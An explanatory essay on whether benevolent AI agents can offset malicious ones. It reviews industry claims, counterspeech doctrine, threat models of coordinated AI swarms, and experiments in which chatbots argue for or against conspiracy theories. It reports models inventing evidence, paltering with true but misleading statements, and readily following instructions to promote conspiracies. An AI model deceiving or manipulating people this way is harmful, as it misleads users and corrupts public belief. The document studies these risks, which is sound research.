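# Can benevolent AI agents offset the harms of malicious ones?

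## The claim that good AI can answer bad AI, and how to test it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text on almost any subject at very little cost. Software that uses them can run social media accounts, hold conversations and carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. A *malicious agent* is an AI system whose operator uses it to deceive, harass, defraud or attack people. A *benevolent agent* is one that someone deploys to reduce such harm by answering false messages, warning people about them or repairing what an attacker has damaged.

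Some of the most influential people in the AI industry expect benevolent agents to keep malicious ones in check. If they are right, companies can release powerful models to anyone and leave defenders to deal with misuse. Otherwise, preventing harm will depend more on measures that stop attacks before they reach anyone, such as limiting access to models or removing fake accounts.

### Who makes the claim

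Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, claimed that good AI can answer bad AI in a July 2024 public letter defending open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run. As TIME reported, he argued that governments and large companies would use their own AI to police "less sophisticated actors" who misuse open models. His argument depends on everyone having access to models of about the same generation. The side with more computing power would then have the advantage, and he assumed this would be the institutions.

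Zuckerberg returned to the argument in August 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He wrote that defenders will have more computing power, which will let them get more intelligence from the same models, and that they will sometimes have better models too. In his courtroom example, a person with the only superintelligent lawyer could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are today. He expects wide access to have the same effect in computer security, and in AI itself, where many agents serving many people would check one another. He also writes that this balance could fail, because a self-improving AI system might learn to get a hundred times more out of the same electricity and then outmatch everyone else combined. For biological weapons, he relies more on controlling physical materials and speeding up cures than on using AI to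 counter AI.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this claim bluntly in an interview that TIME published in February 2024. He said that well-meaning people should stay ahead by making progress quickly, "and then it's my good AI against your bad AI." He expected smarter, good AIs to take down badly behaved ones, as police and armies do with people. A month later, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he explained how this would work for propaganda. A foreign government's persuasive AI would reach only the voter's own AI assistant, which would be at least as smart and would discard the message as a spam filter discards junk mail. LeCun thought neither side would get far ahead because advances spread so fast. As an example, he said that other groups reproduced the Go-playing program AlphaGo within three months.

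LeCun has since left Meta. In a 2026 speech at the United Nations, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he still called the dangers of misuse "very widely overstated". But he based his case on cultural diversity and access to knowledge, and did not mention the contest between good and bad AI.

TIME's interviewer had raised two objections with LeCun. The first was that attack might be easier than defence. LeCun replied that current models gave no real help to people who wanted to make biological weapons, but this was true because the models of early 2024 were weak, and it isn't evidence of how a contest between strong models would go. The second objection was that police and armies hold a monopoly on force, which nobody would hold in a world of open models. He replied that plenty of Americans own powerful weapons even though the police have the legal monopoly.

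The first objection concerns the *offence-defence balance*, which is whether equal spending on attack and defence favours the attacker or the defender. Having more computing power does not guarantee that the defender will win. A defender with ten times the attacker's resources has the advantage only if defending costs less than ten times as much as attacking. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, raised a different objection to Zuckerberg's letter in comments to TIME. "Not all 'large actors' are benevolent," he said, and the most authoritarian states would probably use open models for their own purposes.

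In all these examples except Zuckerberg's courtroom, the good AI polices, patches or filters, and does little arguing. The idea that replying to harmful speech can undo its effect is much older than AI and comes largely from American law.

### The remedy of more speech

In 1927 the United States Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Anita Whitney, who had attended a meeting to organise a branch of the Communist Party. Justice Louis Brandeis agreed with the result, but wrote in a separate opinion that where discussion can expose a falsehood, "the remedy to be applied is more speech, not enforced silence" (excerpted in the National Constitution Center's *Whitney v. California (1927)*). Lawyers call this principle the counterspeech doctrine, and according to the Freedom Forum's *‘More Speech, Not Enforced Silence’*, American courts have invoked it repeatedly since.

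People who quote the sentence often drop its opening words, "If there be time". Brandeis used them to allow for emergencies, in which a serious evil arrives before anyone can discuss it fully. He also preferred speech because he held that liberty is an end in itself and that repression breeds hate, and neither reason depends on speech's power to persuade. So the doctrine may be a sound limit on what governments can forbid even if replies change very few minds. But Brandeis also claimed, without offering evidence, that discussion is "ordinarily adequate protection" against harmful doctrines. Buerger (2024) points this out in *Counterspeech*, a review of the research, and finds the same lack of evidence in the statements of platform executives. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, told an audience at Davos in 2016 that counterspeech was "by far" the best answer to hate.

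*Counterspeech* is a direct reply to hateful or false speech that tries to influence the speaker or the onlookers. How we judge it depends heavily on which of the two it aims to influence. Most of the counterspeakers Buerger and her colleagues interviewed write for the hundreds or thousands of people reading along, and don't expect to convert the person they answer. They count it a success if those readers don't join the abuse or begin to object to it themselves.

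Automating counterspeech raises a difficulty that Brandeis did not have to consider. Benesch and Buerger (2024), in *Can AI Rescue Democracy?*, grant that a bot can work at a scale no group of people can match and that insults do not hurt it. But they oppose automated replies, which they compare to sending robots to march at a protest because it is raining. They argue that counterspeech does good partly because people under attack see others stand up for them and silent readers find the courage to speak. They would rather have AI help human volunteers find the posts that need an answer. In March 2024 they also thought AI was not funny or nimble enough for the work. Newer models may be, but the argument about solidarity does not depend on how well AI writes.

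### Why the two sides may not be evenly matched

The most direct challenge to the idea of an even contest appeared in the journal *Science* in January 2026. Its 22 authors include the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the journalist Maria Ressa and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang. The threat that Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, describe is the *AI swarm*, a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties:

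1. The agents keep lasting identities and memories.
2. They work towards shared goals but vary their tone and content.
3. They adjust as they go to engagement, to signals from the platform and to the way people respond.
4. They need very little human oversight.
5. They can operate on several platforms.

Older networks of automated accounts mostly posted repetitive messages on a schedule, and platforms caught them by looking for accounts that behaved suspiciously alike. But the accounts in an AI swarm could each write like a different person. A reader might then see what looks like agreement among dozens of strangers, and people tend to follow what their peers seem to think more than evidence.

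Malicious AI swarms are still largely a forecast. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026), a study of the risks in Africa, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues found no clear evidence that anyone was running fully autonomous swarms at scale. They expect operations that mix people and AI to come first, with people supplying strategy, local knowledge and credible accounts, and AI supplying volume, translation and many variations on a message.

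In *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues give two reasons why pro-social swarms can't simply counter malicious ones. First, social media platforms often reward posts that provoke outrage, fear or group loyalty, so a manipulator's message tends to travel further than a careful, civil one. Second, honest actors may not deceive, impersonate or exploit people's emotions, which are the methods that make malicious swarms effective. Schroeder and colleagues don't quantify either effect, and say only that these factors "might" give malicious swarms the advantage. The two effects can be measured separately, because the reward for outrage affects how many people see the pro-social response, while the ban on deceit affects how much it persuades those who see it.

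Schroeder and colleagues think that, within strict limits, defensive agents could spread accurate information and warn communities that an attack is coming. They place these agents late in the sequence of countermeasures, after systems that detect coordinated accounts, for cases "where manipulation slips through". They call them perhaps the most dangerous of the countermeasures, since a government could use the same tool to drown out dissent. They would accept them only with independent oversight and public, auditable criteria for what counts as a manipulative campaign. Every defensive message would have to carry a clear watermark and openly label its source. The agents could step in only after someone had detected and verified the manipulation, and they would have to put precision before volume, because a platform full of well-meant synthetic text would also bury human voices.

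The conditions are reasonable, but they limit benevolent agents in ways that don't limit a malicious swarm. Verification takes time, and having enough time was Brandeis's condition. Precision limits the number of people an agent can answer. The label is a form of *disclosure*, which means telling people that they are dealing with an AI or what it is trying to make them believe. Disclosure may change how they take the message.

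### What researchers measure

Defenders have a few methods besides counterspeech. *Counter-messaging* is an organised campaign against a hostile one, whether or not it replies to particular posts. *Debunking* means arguing against a false claim that a person already believes or has just encountered. *Prebunking* means warning people about a false claim or a manipulation technique before they encounter it.

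*Reach* is the share of the people exposed to a harmful message who also see the answer to it. A correction can have ten million readers and still have a reach of zero if none of them saw the falsehood. The African study shows how people can hear a false story but miss its correction. Only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide, but a false story can spread from them to people who are offline through radio and word of mouth. Schroeder and colleagues warn that an online fact-check may not reach those people.

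*Effect size* is how much a message changes the beliefs or behavior of the people who receive it. Researchers may give it in points on a scale from 0 to 100, such as a rating of how sure someone is that a claim is true. For outcomes that either happen or don't, such as voting, they use percentage points. They may also express the change in standard deviations, written *d*, which compares it with the ordinary spread of answers between people. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, a change of 5 points is a *d* of 0.2.

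Most effect sizes come from survey experiments, in which researchers show a message to a random subset of participants and compare their answers with everyone else's. Buerger summarises a similar online experiment from 2018 that looked at what people wrote. Amalia Álvarez-Benjumea and Fabian Winter showed 180 people one of four versions of a discussion thread and asked them to add a comment. People wrote fewer hostile comments when the researchers had removed earlier extreme ones. There was no significant difference when the hateful comments stayed up with critical replies beside them. With about 45 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, and nobody in the thread could answer back.

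Such studies can't show how many people would come across a message in ordinary life, because the researchers show it to every participant who is meant to see it. A *field experiment*, which is a randomised trial on people in their ordinary surroundings, comes closer. George Berry and Sean Taylor ran one as part of a product test at Facebook. Changing the order of comments put better ones in front of users, and the users who joined in then wrote better comments themselves.

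An answer can also *backfire*, meaning that it produces a worse outcome than doing nothing, either among the people it addresses or among bystanders. A reply might spread a rumour to readers who had missed it, or push a hostile commenter into posting more. A study that measures only the intended audience will miss the harm among bystanders.

### A rough formula for the harm offset

These quantities combine into an estimate of how much of an attack's harm an answer undoes:

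**share of harm offset ≈ reach × (effect of the answer ÷ effect of the attack) × fraction of the answer's effect that lasts − side effects**

Both effects must be in the same unit. The side effects count as a share of the original harm.

Suppose 1,000 people see a false story about a hospital, and each becomes 10 points more confident that the hospital is dangerous. Someone then publishes a correction that only 100 of them see. It moves each of those 100 back by the full 10 points, never wears off and annoys nobody. The share of harm offset is 0.1 × (10 ÷ 10) × 1 − 0 = 0.1, so nine tenths of the harm remains even though the correction worked completely on everyone who saw it.

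In this example, only greater reach would help, not better arguments, because the correction already undoes all the damage in everyone who reads it. If the correction instead undoes half the damage and half of that effect fades, the share of total damage undone falls to 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%. Because the factors multiply, one low value keeps the result low however high the others are. Language models make it easy to write a thousand replies instead of one, but the extra replies increase reach only if people who saw the falsehood read them.

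The product is crude and leaves out several things that could push the answer either way. It uses averages, so if the 100 people who read the correction were careful people who had never believed the story, the formula would still give 10% even though the correction offset nothing. It also treats harm as proportional to belief, but some harms have a threshold. A one-point shift may change nothing in most elections but decide a very close one. Attackers also adapt, and may drop a story once it has been answered well and start another.

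The effects of an attack and of the answer to it both fade, so a fair comparison measures both on the date when people act. A correction that arrives after the vote, or after the victim has sent the money, offsets nothing, however persuasive it is. Prebunking and LeCun's filter prevent harm, whereas a reply has to undo it. But a filter protects only the people who have one, so its effect still depends on how many people use it.

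Some of the damage has little to do with what people believe. Schroeder and colleagues describe swarms that harass a journalist or politician until the target withdraws from public life, and networks of websites that seem to exist mainly so that language models will absorb their contents. Replying to readers repairs neither kind of damage. The researchers add that some attackers may even welcome exposure, since learning that much of what they read online is fake is enough to make people more distrustful.

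The hardest number to find is often the effect of the attack. In the Russian Internet Research Agency's operation on Twitter in 2016, Schroeder and colleagues note, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. An answer aimed at that 1% could therefore have covered most of the exposure, while one spread evenly over all users would have gone almost entirely to people who had seen little or nothing. But with no detected effect, the formula gives no useful result, because it divides by something close to zero. The operation may still have done other harm, since one of its aims was to sow distrust. AI may also have changed how much such operations achieve, but *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, October 2026) still treats it as an open question whether foreign influence campaigns move public opinion, even though AI can now make them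 larger and better.

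## A chatbot that argues for and against conspiracy theories

In an experiment, researchers can measure the effects of both an attack and the response to it, which they can't do in most real influence campaigns. Since 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook, David Rand and co-authors have run experiments in which a chatbot talks with people about conspiracy theories. In most of them the chatbot argues against the theory, but in one series it argues against the theory with half of the participants and for it with the other half. That series is the closest direct test of whether the same AI is more persuasive when it argues for the truth.

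### The 2024 experiments

Many psychologists thought conspiracy beliefs were almost immune to evidence, because people hold them out of a desire for certainty, control or a sense of being special, which facts don't supply. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) proposed a simpler explanation: earlier corrections had been too generic. Believers often know a lot about their theory and may hold it for different reasons, so a standard rebuttal doesn't address much of what convinces each of them.

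Their two main experiments covered 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each described the theory and the evidence for it in their own words. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, condensed this into one sentence, and the participant rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Some participants then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which was given their stated reasons and told to change their minds. The others talked with the model about an unrelated topic, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets. The conversations took 8.4 minutes on average, and afterwards everyone rated the sentence again.

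Among people who argued with the AI, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the comparison group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. Both were drops of about 20% from the starting level. In the first experiment, 27.4% of the people who had argued with the AI ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the comparison group. The researchers contacted participants again after ten days and after two months and found no sign that the effect had faded. About 14% did not answer the follow-up, but even if all of them had returned to their old belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

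The two effects were 1.15 and 0.79 standard deviations, compared with an average of 0.16 in earlier research on countering conspiracy theories. Part of that gap arises because the experiments admitted only people who rated their theory at 50 or above. Their starting answers therefore varied little, which makes any change look large in standard deviations, so points on the scale are a safer guide.

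The effect shrank to 5.8 points among people who called the theory extremely important to how they see the world. All the participants were taking a paid survey, and Costello and colleagues thought it "quite unlikely" that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to such a chatbot. They left open whether an AI would be as persuasive when arguing for something false.

### The same model on both sides

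Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) took up that question in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. The paper first appeared in January 2026 with three studies and 2,724 participants, and now has four studies and 3,996 participants. The researchers recruited people who were unsure about a theory, rating it between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned each person to an AI that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. This let them compare promotion and debunking among the same kind of people, rather than promotion among sceptics and debunking among believers. Both AIs had the same instructions except for which side to argue. They were to make the most compelling case possible and were free to invent evidence.

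Study 1 had 1,092 participants and used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief in the theory rose by nearly 14 points when the chatbot argued for it and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The difference in size between these effects could be due to chance. The study had no control group that talked about an unrelated subject, so the figures only compare belief before and after the conversation. But participants started near the middle of the scale, at about 55 on average, and had little reason to drift far in either direction on their own.

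The AI's effect on belief varied by subject. For COVID-19 theories, it raised belief by 20.5 points when arguing for them and lowered it by 17.5 when arguing against them. For theories about manipulated US elections, it raised belief by 13.6 points but lowered it by only 5.6, a drop not distinguishable from zero among the 56 people who chose that subject.

The two AIs also differed in how their effects were spread across people, which the averages don't show. Debunking moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, about twice the share that promotion did, while promotion produced more small and moderate shifts. So the promoting AI left many people thinking there might be something in the theory, while the debunking AI moved fewer people, but more of them gave it up almost entirely. Which matters more depends on the harm. A little doubt spread over many people may be enough to lower vaccination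 rates, whereas violence needs only a few people who are certain. Promotion did sometimes produce certainty. One participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99, and by the end they were writing that everyone had to stand up and help bring change.

People also liked the promoting AI better. They rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5, against 3.84 for the debunking AI's, and said it was more collaborative and gave them more new information. Trust in generative AI rose after both kinds of conversation, by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale after promotion and 0.37 after debunking. The promoting AI may have scored higher on these measures because participants had chosen theories they found half plausible, so it agreed with something they already suspected while the debunking AI contradicted them. They rated the two as equally unbiased,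 which suggests that they could not tell from the conversation which one was misleading them.

Conversation itself may make people less wary. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". This increases an honest chatbot's influence as much as a dishonest one's.

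Study 2 repeated the experiment on 814 people using the ordinary GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place. The results were similar: belief rose 11.9 points when the model argued for a conspiracy theory and fell 12.9 points when it argued against one. The model argued for conspiracy theories as readily as the version without safeguards.

### How true statements can mislead

In study 3, the researchers kept the ordinary GPT-4o but instructed it to "always use accurate and truthful arguments" instead of letting it invent evidence. Among 818 participants, arguing for a conspiracy theory now raised belief in it by less than 5 points, while arguing against it still lowered belief by about 11. The researchers did not register a separate analysis plan for this study in advance, and they treat its results as exploratory.

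Some of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the AI was told to promote the theory but did not. In these, it often began by presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points. But promotion was also weaker when the AI followed its instructions, with 64% of the effect that the ordinary model had in study 2. Most of the theories people name have less true evidence for them than against them, so a rule that allows only true evidence weakens arguments for them more than arguments against them.

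Even so, 64% is a lot to get out of accurate statements. The researchers call the technique *paltering*, which means using true statements to create a false impression. The AI can pick out suggestive facts, leave out the context that explains them, or put two true statements side by side so that the reader draws a false conclusion. For example, to persuade someone that NASA faked the Moon landings, it can truthfully say that the flag in the Apollo photographs stands out from its pole as if in a wind, and that there is no wind on the Moon. It can leave out that a horizontal rod along the top edge held the flag up. A fact-checker who checks each sentence separately will find nothing false.

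The AI relied on such arguments even when it was free to lie. Most of the study 1 model's claims for conspiracy theories were accurate. An automated fact-checking system found that about 27% of them were false, compared with 12% of its claims when debunking. Even in the quarter of conversations where the AI's claims promoting a theory were most accurate, belief rose by 10.7 points in study 1 and 11.5 in study 2. A filter that removed only false claims would therefore leave much of the harm.

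This is mostly good news for benevolent agents, since the debunking AI was almost as effective when it had to stick to the truth. But someone who wants to spread a conspiracy theory will not instruct an AI to be truthful. The instruction could restrain malicious users if the company that runs the model built it in so that they could not switch it off. A company has no such control over an open model, because users can alter it. Costello and colleagues present the instruction as a proof of concept and do not expect it to stop determined misuse.

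### Newer models, and what people would post

Study 4 gave some evidence of how much the company's choices matter. It randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four leading models of early 2026, each with its normal safeguards and permission to invent evidence.

| Model | Conversations in which it promoted the theory as instructed | Share of false claims when promoting | Change in belief when promoting (points) |
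|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction to promote the theory and argued against it, so even people assigned to a promoting AI ended up believing it less. The other three models promoted it readily. Of those three, the one with the fewest false claims had the largest effect, though the margins of error overlap and three models are too few to prove anything. When debunking, Claude lowered belief by 17.1 points, Grok by 18.5 and Gemini by 25.3.

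All these figures are larger than GPT-4o's in the earlier studies, whether the model argued for or against conspiracy theories. The newer models also wrote about twice as much per conversation. The companies have since replaced all four models, so the exact sizes are already out of date, and if one version of a model refuses, the next may not. An attacker can also choose the most willing model available, so another model's refusal does little to help a defender.

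Study 4 also tested whether the conversations would change what people say in public. Before and after talking to the AI, each participant wrote an imaginary social media post about the theory and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share of people who would publish a post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish one against it rose by 22.2. Promotion had much less effect. The share who would publish a post in favour rose by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, both just short of statistical significance, and by about 4 with Gemini.

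So the AI could make people believe a conspiracy theory more easily than it could make them willing to share it. The researchers suggest that people are careful about sharing claims that might turn out to be false, because doing so can damage their reputation. If so, debunking has an extra advantage when a story needs ordinary people to spread it, and Costello and colleagues think debunking bots might win overall against bots that promote conspiracy theories. That may be optimistic, because the study measured only whether people said they would share a claim, although the researchers cite other work in which such stated intentions predicted real sharing fairly well. More importantly, an AI swarm does not need its readers to repeat its messages, because it can repeat them from hundreds of its own accounts.

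### Why the correction worked so well

Everyone who had talked to an AI promoting a conspiracy theory received a correction before leaving the study. In study 1, the correction erased the increase in belief of nearly 14 points and left belief 5.8 points below its starting level. In study 2, belief ended 3.2 points below its starting level. On its face, this is the strongest evidence available that a benevolent agent can undo what a malicious one has done.

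The correction had two stages. Participants first read a notice that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and had to confirm that they understood they had probably seen false claims. They then talked with a fresh copy of a model, which had the full transcript of the first conversation and the instructions behind it, and whose task was to find and rebut each false claim. Participants rated their belief again right after this second conversation.

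In the rough formula for the harm offset, reach was 1 because the researchers gave everyone the correction. The correction removed about 1.4 times as much belief as the promoting AI had added, and its effect had no time to fade. The formula therefore gives an offset of about 140%, which only side effects, if there were any, would lower. If the same correction had reached one in ten of the people affected, it would have offset about 14% of the harm. Outside a laboratory, people who see a falsehood may well never see its correction.

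A real defender would struggle to reproduce the other conditions too. The operator of a malicious chatbot will not hand over its private conversations, so the defender would have to guess which claims had persuaded each person. If the attacker used an AI swarm, there may not be a single conversation to rebut. Someone could pick up a belief over several weeks from dozens of accounts that seem to belong to strangers, and later not remember where it came from. A defender also cannot honestly tell people that they have probably been misled until somebody has detected the campaign. In the experiment, the warning came from the researchers, who knew exactly what had happened and whom the participants had good reason to believe.

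No group received only the notice or only the rebuttal, so the design cannot show how much each contributed to the result. The answer matters to defenders. If people dropped their new belief mainly because they learned that the source had lied, a defender who exposed a campaign would hardly need to argue, but exposure alone would achieve little if the rebuttal was the main cause. Study 4 offers a small clue. The researchers also gave the corrective conversation to people who had talked to a debunking AI, and the effect of the debunking survived, so the corrective conversation evidently does more than push people back towards their old opinion.

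In study 4, the older GPT-4o delivered every correction, even to people whom newer models had misled, and still reversed the effect. So the defender may not need the better model that Zuckerberg and LeCun want it to have. But GPT-4o had a captive audience and much better information than any defender is likely to get.

People who heard the promoting AI and then the correction finished with a stronger belief in the conspiracy theory than people who talked only to a debunking AI, even though the first group also received a warning and an extra conversation. In study 1, belief ended 5.8 points below its starting level in the corrected group and 12.1 points below in the debunking-only group. In study 2 the gap was wider, at 3.2 points against 12.9. The comparison is not exact, because the corrective AI had instructions to rebut particular false claims, while the debunking AI had instructions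 to attack the theory as a whole.

Nobody knows how long these effects last. The two-month result from 2024 concerns believers who talked to a debunking AI. Researchers haven't measured whether a belief newly created by a chatbot lasts as long, and ethical rules make this hard to test, since they can't deceive people and leave them uncorrected for two months. If such beliefs fade by themselves, the correction undid harm that would have disappeared anyway. If they last but the correction fades, the 140% figure is too high.

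### What does the persuading

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested why the debunking conversations work. It repeated the 2024 design with 2,193 believers across two experiments, removing one possible cause at a time. For example, if the AI persuaded people because it seemed neutral, then telling them in advance that it would try to change their minds should make it less persuasive. The first experiment used GPT-4 and had 1,290 participants, whose belief at the start averaged about 82.

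| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI aims to inform, not to persuade | 11.6 |
| AI writes about half as much | 13.8 |
| Researchers present the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Researchers announce that the AI will try to change people's minds | 9.1 |
| AI uses no evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the last version differed clearly from the standard one. In it, the AI still said that the theory was false, but used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling instead of evidence. In 91% of these conversations, its first message asked participants to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. This version was as friendly as the standard one but about a third as persuasive. Across the different versions, belief fell further when the AI's first message relied more on facts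 and credible sources, while building rapport made no measurable difference. When asked what had persuaded them, most participants mentioned facts and logic.

This fits the earlier finding that the truth-only rule barely hurt debunking. It also helps explain why promotion worked, since people who can't check a fact during the conversation can't tell whether it was invented. A malicious chatbot can therefore use whatever makes a benevolent one persuasive, and it can also make up facts.

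The result on disclosure is encouraging but weak. Announcing the AI's purpose reduced its average effect by less than 2 points, but the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the effect. The true reduction could be anything from nothing to about 6 points. Participants also already knew they were talking to an AI, so the announcement revealed only its purpose. Disclosure may weaken the effect more in politics, where people have stronger reasons to resist the other side.

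The second experiment used GPT-5.2 and had 903 participants. The standard conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 for a conversation about something else. A third group received a single message that answered their own reasons for the belief, and could not reply. Their belief fell by 11.8 points. The researchers estimate that the message had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. This matters for scale because a defender can post a message under a false claim far more easily than get a stranger to talk for eight minutes.

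But the message replied to reasons that the participant had written out at the researchers' request. A short comment on social media usually contains much less for the AI to respond to. In *Debunking with Dialogue?* (2025), researchers asked GPT-4o and two open models, Llama 3 and Mistral, to use strategies from psychological research in replies to comments that promoted conspiracy theories. The replies were often generic, repetitive or superficial, dwelt too much on people's fears, and frequently contained invented facts. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but a generic reply lacks what *Just the Facts* found to matter, and opponents can easily use an invented fact to discredit a benevolent agent.

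The participants may also have been easier to persuade than the believers a defender would most like to reach. They had joined a paid survey without knowing that it was about conspiracy theories, and fairly few left when they found out. But people whose trust in AI was well below average still lowered their belief by about 10.7 points across this and the 2024 experiments. The drop was 7.3 points among people who said that most of their friends and family shared the theory.

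### Conspiracy theories about recent events

Most theories in these experiments were old, so the AI could draw on years of published rebuttals. A malicious campaign may have its greatest effect in the first days after an event, when little evidence exists. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested debunking under those conditions. One experiment ran 3 to 11 days after a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally in July 2024, and another ran 6 to 8 days after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The analysis included 472 people with conspiratorial views in the first and 1,042 in the second. Even a prepared research team had difficulty responding before the theories spread. Within a week of the Trump shooting, half of a representative sample of Americans had heard the claim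 that it was staged, and 11% believed it.

Both experiments used a version of Google's Gemini Pro. The AI lowered belief by about 7 points after the Trump shooting and 7.5 after Kirk's death, compared with people who talked to it about cats and dogs. These effects are roughly half as large as those of the 2024 conversations about established theories, though those conversations used a different model and a different kind of participant. A third group read a list of 15 verified facts with sources, which is closer than a conversation to the usual form of official corrections. The AI lowered belief by 5.6 points more than the list did in the first experiment and 6.5 more in the second, so the list alone lowered it by only about a point.

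After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, the AI used less factual argument than it does on old theories. It relied more on pointing out how little anyone knew, asking questions and recommending credible sources. More was known about Kirk's killer, and the AI argued about that case much as it does about old theories. Pointing out that something isn't known yet is a reasoned argument, and often the only honest one in the first week. These results are therefore consistent with *Just the Facts*, whose weakest version excluded reasoned argument as well as evidence.

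The defending AI can also be wrong about recent events. In 34 conversations after Kirk's death, it wrongly told people that he had not been murdered, probably because its training data ended before the shooting. The researchers kept these conversations in their analysis, and leaving them out made little difference to the immediate results. Such errors could do much more damage in a public campaign, where a few screenshots of an official chatbot denying a well-known murder would help anyone who wanted to claim a cover-up.

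In the Trump experiment, 32 people dropped out of the debunking conversation, compared with 3 from the one about cats and dogs and none from the fact list, even though the debunking group was only about twice as large as each of the others. The analysis counts the dropouts as unchanged, so they don't inflate the result. But the participants were paid and had already agreed to take a survey. Members of the public who meet such a chatbot online would have even less reason to stay.

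The evidence on lasting effects is mixed. Two months after the first experiment, police found a second gunman on Trump's property, and the researchers surveyed 270 of the original believers about it. The odds of saying that only a powerful few would ever know the truth were about half as high among those who had talked to the debunking AI as among the others. The Kirk follow-up deserves more weight because it was larger, with 872 people, and the researchers had registered their analysis in advance. It took place about a month later, after a mass shooting at a Michigan church. The earlier conversation had no detectable effect on conspiracy beliefs about that attack. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, but the difference shrank to 2.3 points and lost statistical significance once the researchers adjusted for who returned for the follow-up. Both follow-ups asked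 about later events and other theories, so they don't show whether belief in a conspiracy behind the original shooting stayed lower.

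## What honesty costs a persuasive chatbot

Schroeder and colleagues argued that honest actors are at a disadvantage because they cannot use a manipulator's methods. In the conspiracy experiments, the debunking AI lost very little persuasiveness by keeping to the truth, but the evidence was mostly on its side. Political questions, such as whether to raise the minimum wage, are a harder test because both sides have reasonable arguments and can use the same chatbot. Experiments on political persuasion therefore give a better idea of how much persuasiveness operators lose by keeping a chatbot accurate, labelling it as an AI or telling people what it is trying to do.

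### Accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of it, and then rated it again. The 707 positions were balanced between left and right. On average, the chatbots moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, and by 15.2 points among those who had disagreed at the start.

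Hackenburg and colleagues found that reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and talking with it moved them by about 3 points more. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained, whereas the effect in the 2024 conspiracy experiments showed no fading after two months.

Using a larger model helped less than Zuckerberg's and LeCun's arguments suggest. The researchers estimated that ten times the computing power of the leading models would add only 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI changed the later stages of training for the newer one. The researchers also built a system that generated at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the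 older GPT-4o. Either side can therefore make up for a weak model with fairly cheap training.

Giving people plenty of facts and evidence was the most persuasive of the eight persuasion strategies the researchers tried, which included storytelling and appeals to moral values. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. But the researchers also had an AI with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and found that several of the changes that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate.

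| Change to the chatbot | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Sending the reply predicted to persuade most (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on conversations that had persuaded people (open models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| Telling the model to invent evidence (Llama 3.1 405B) | −0.7, not significant | −2.5 |
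| Most persuasive combination of settings, compared with the average | +6.5 | −13.7 |

The false claims don't seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. Telling a model to invent evidence did not increase its persuasiveness, and chatbots that made more false claims were no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore lean towards treating falsehoods as a by-product. Presumably a chatbot that has to produce 25 factual claims in one conversation includes more false ones than a chatbot that produces five. But the instruction to invent evidence was a weak test, because it made only 2.5% more of the claims false. A chatbot that made far more false claims might have been more persuasive.

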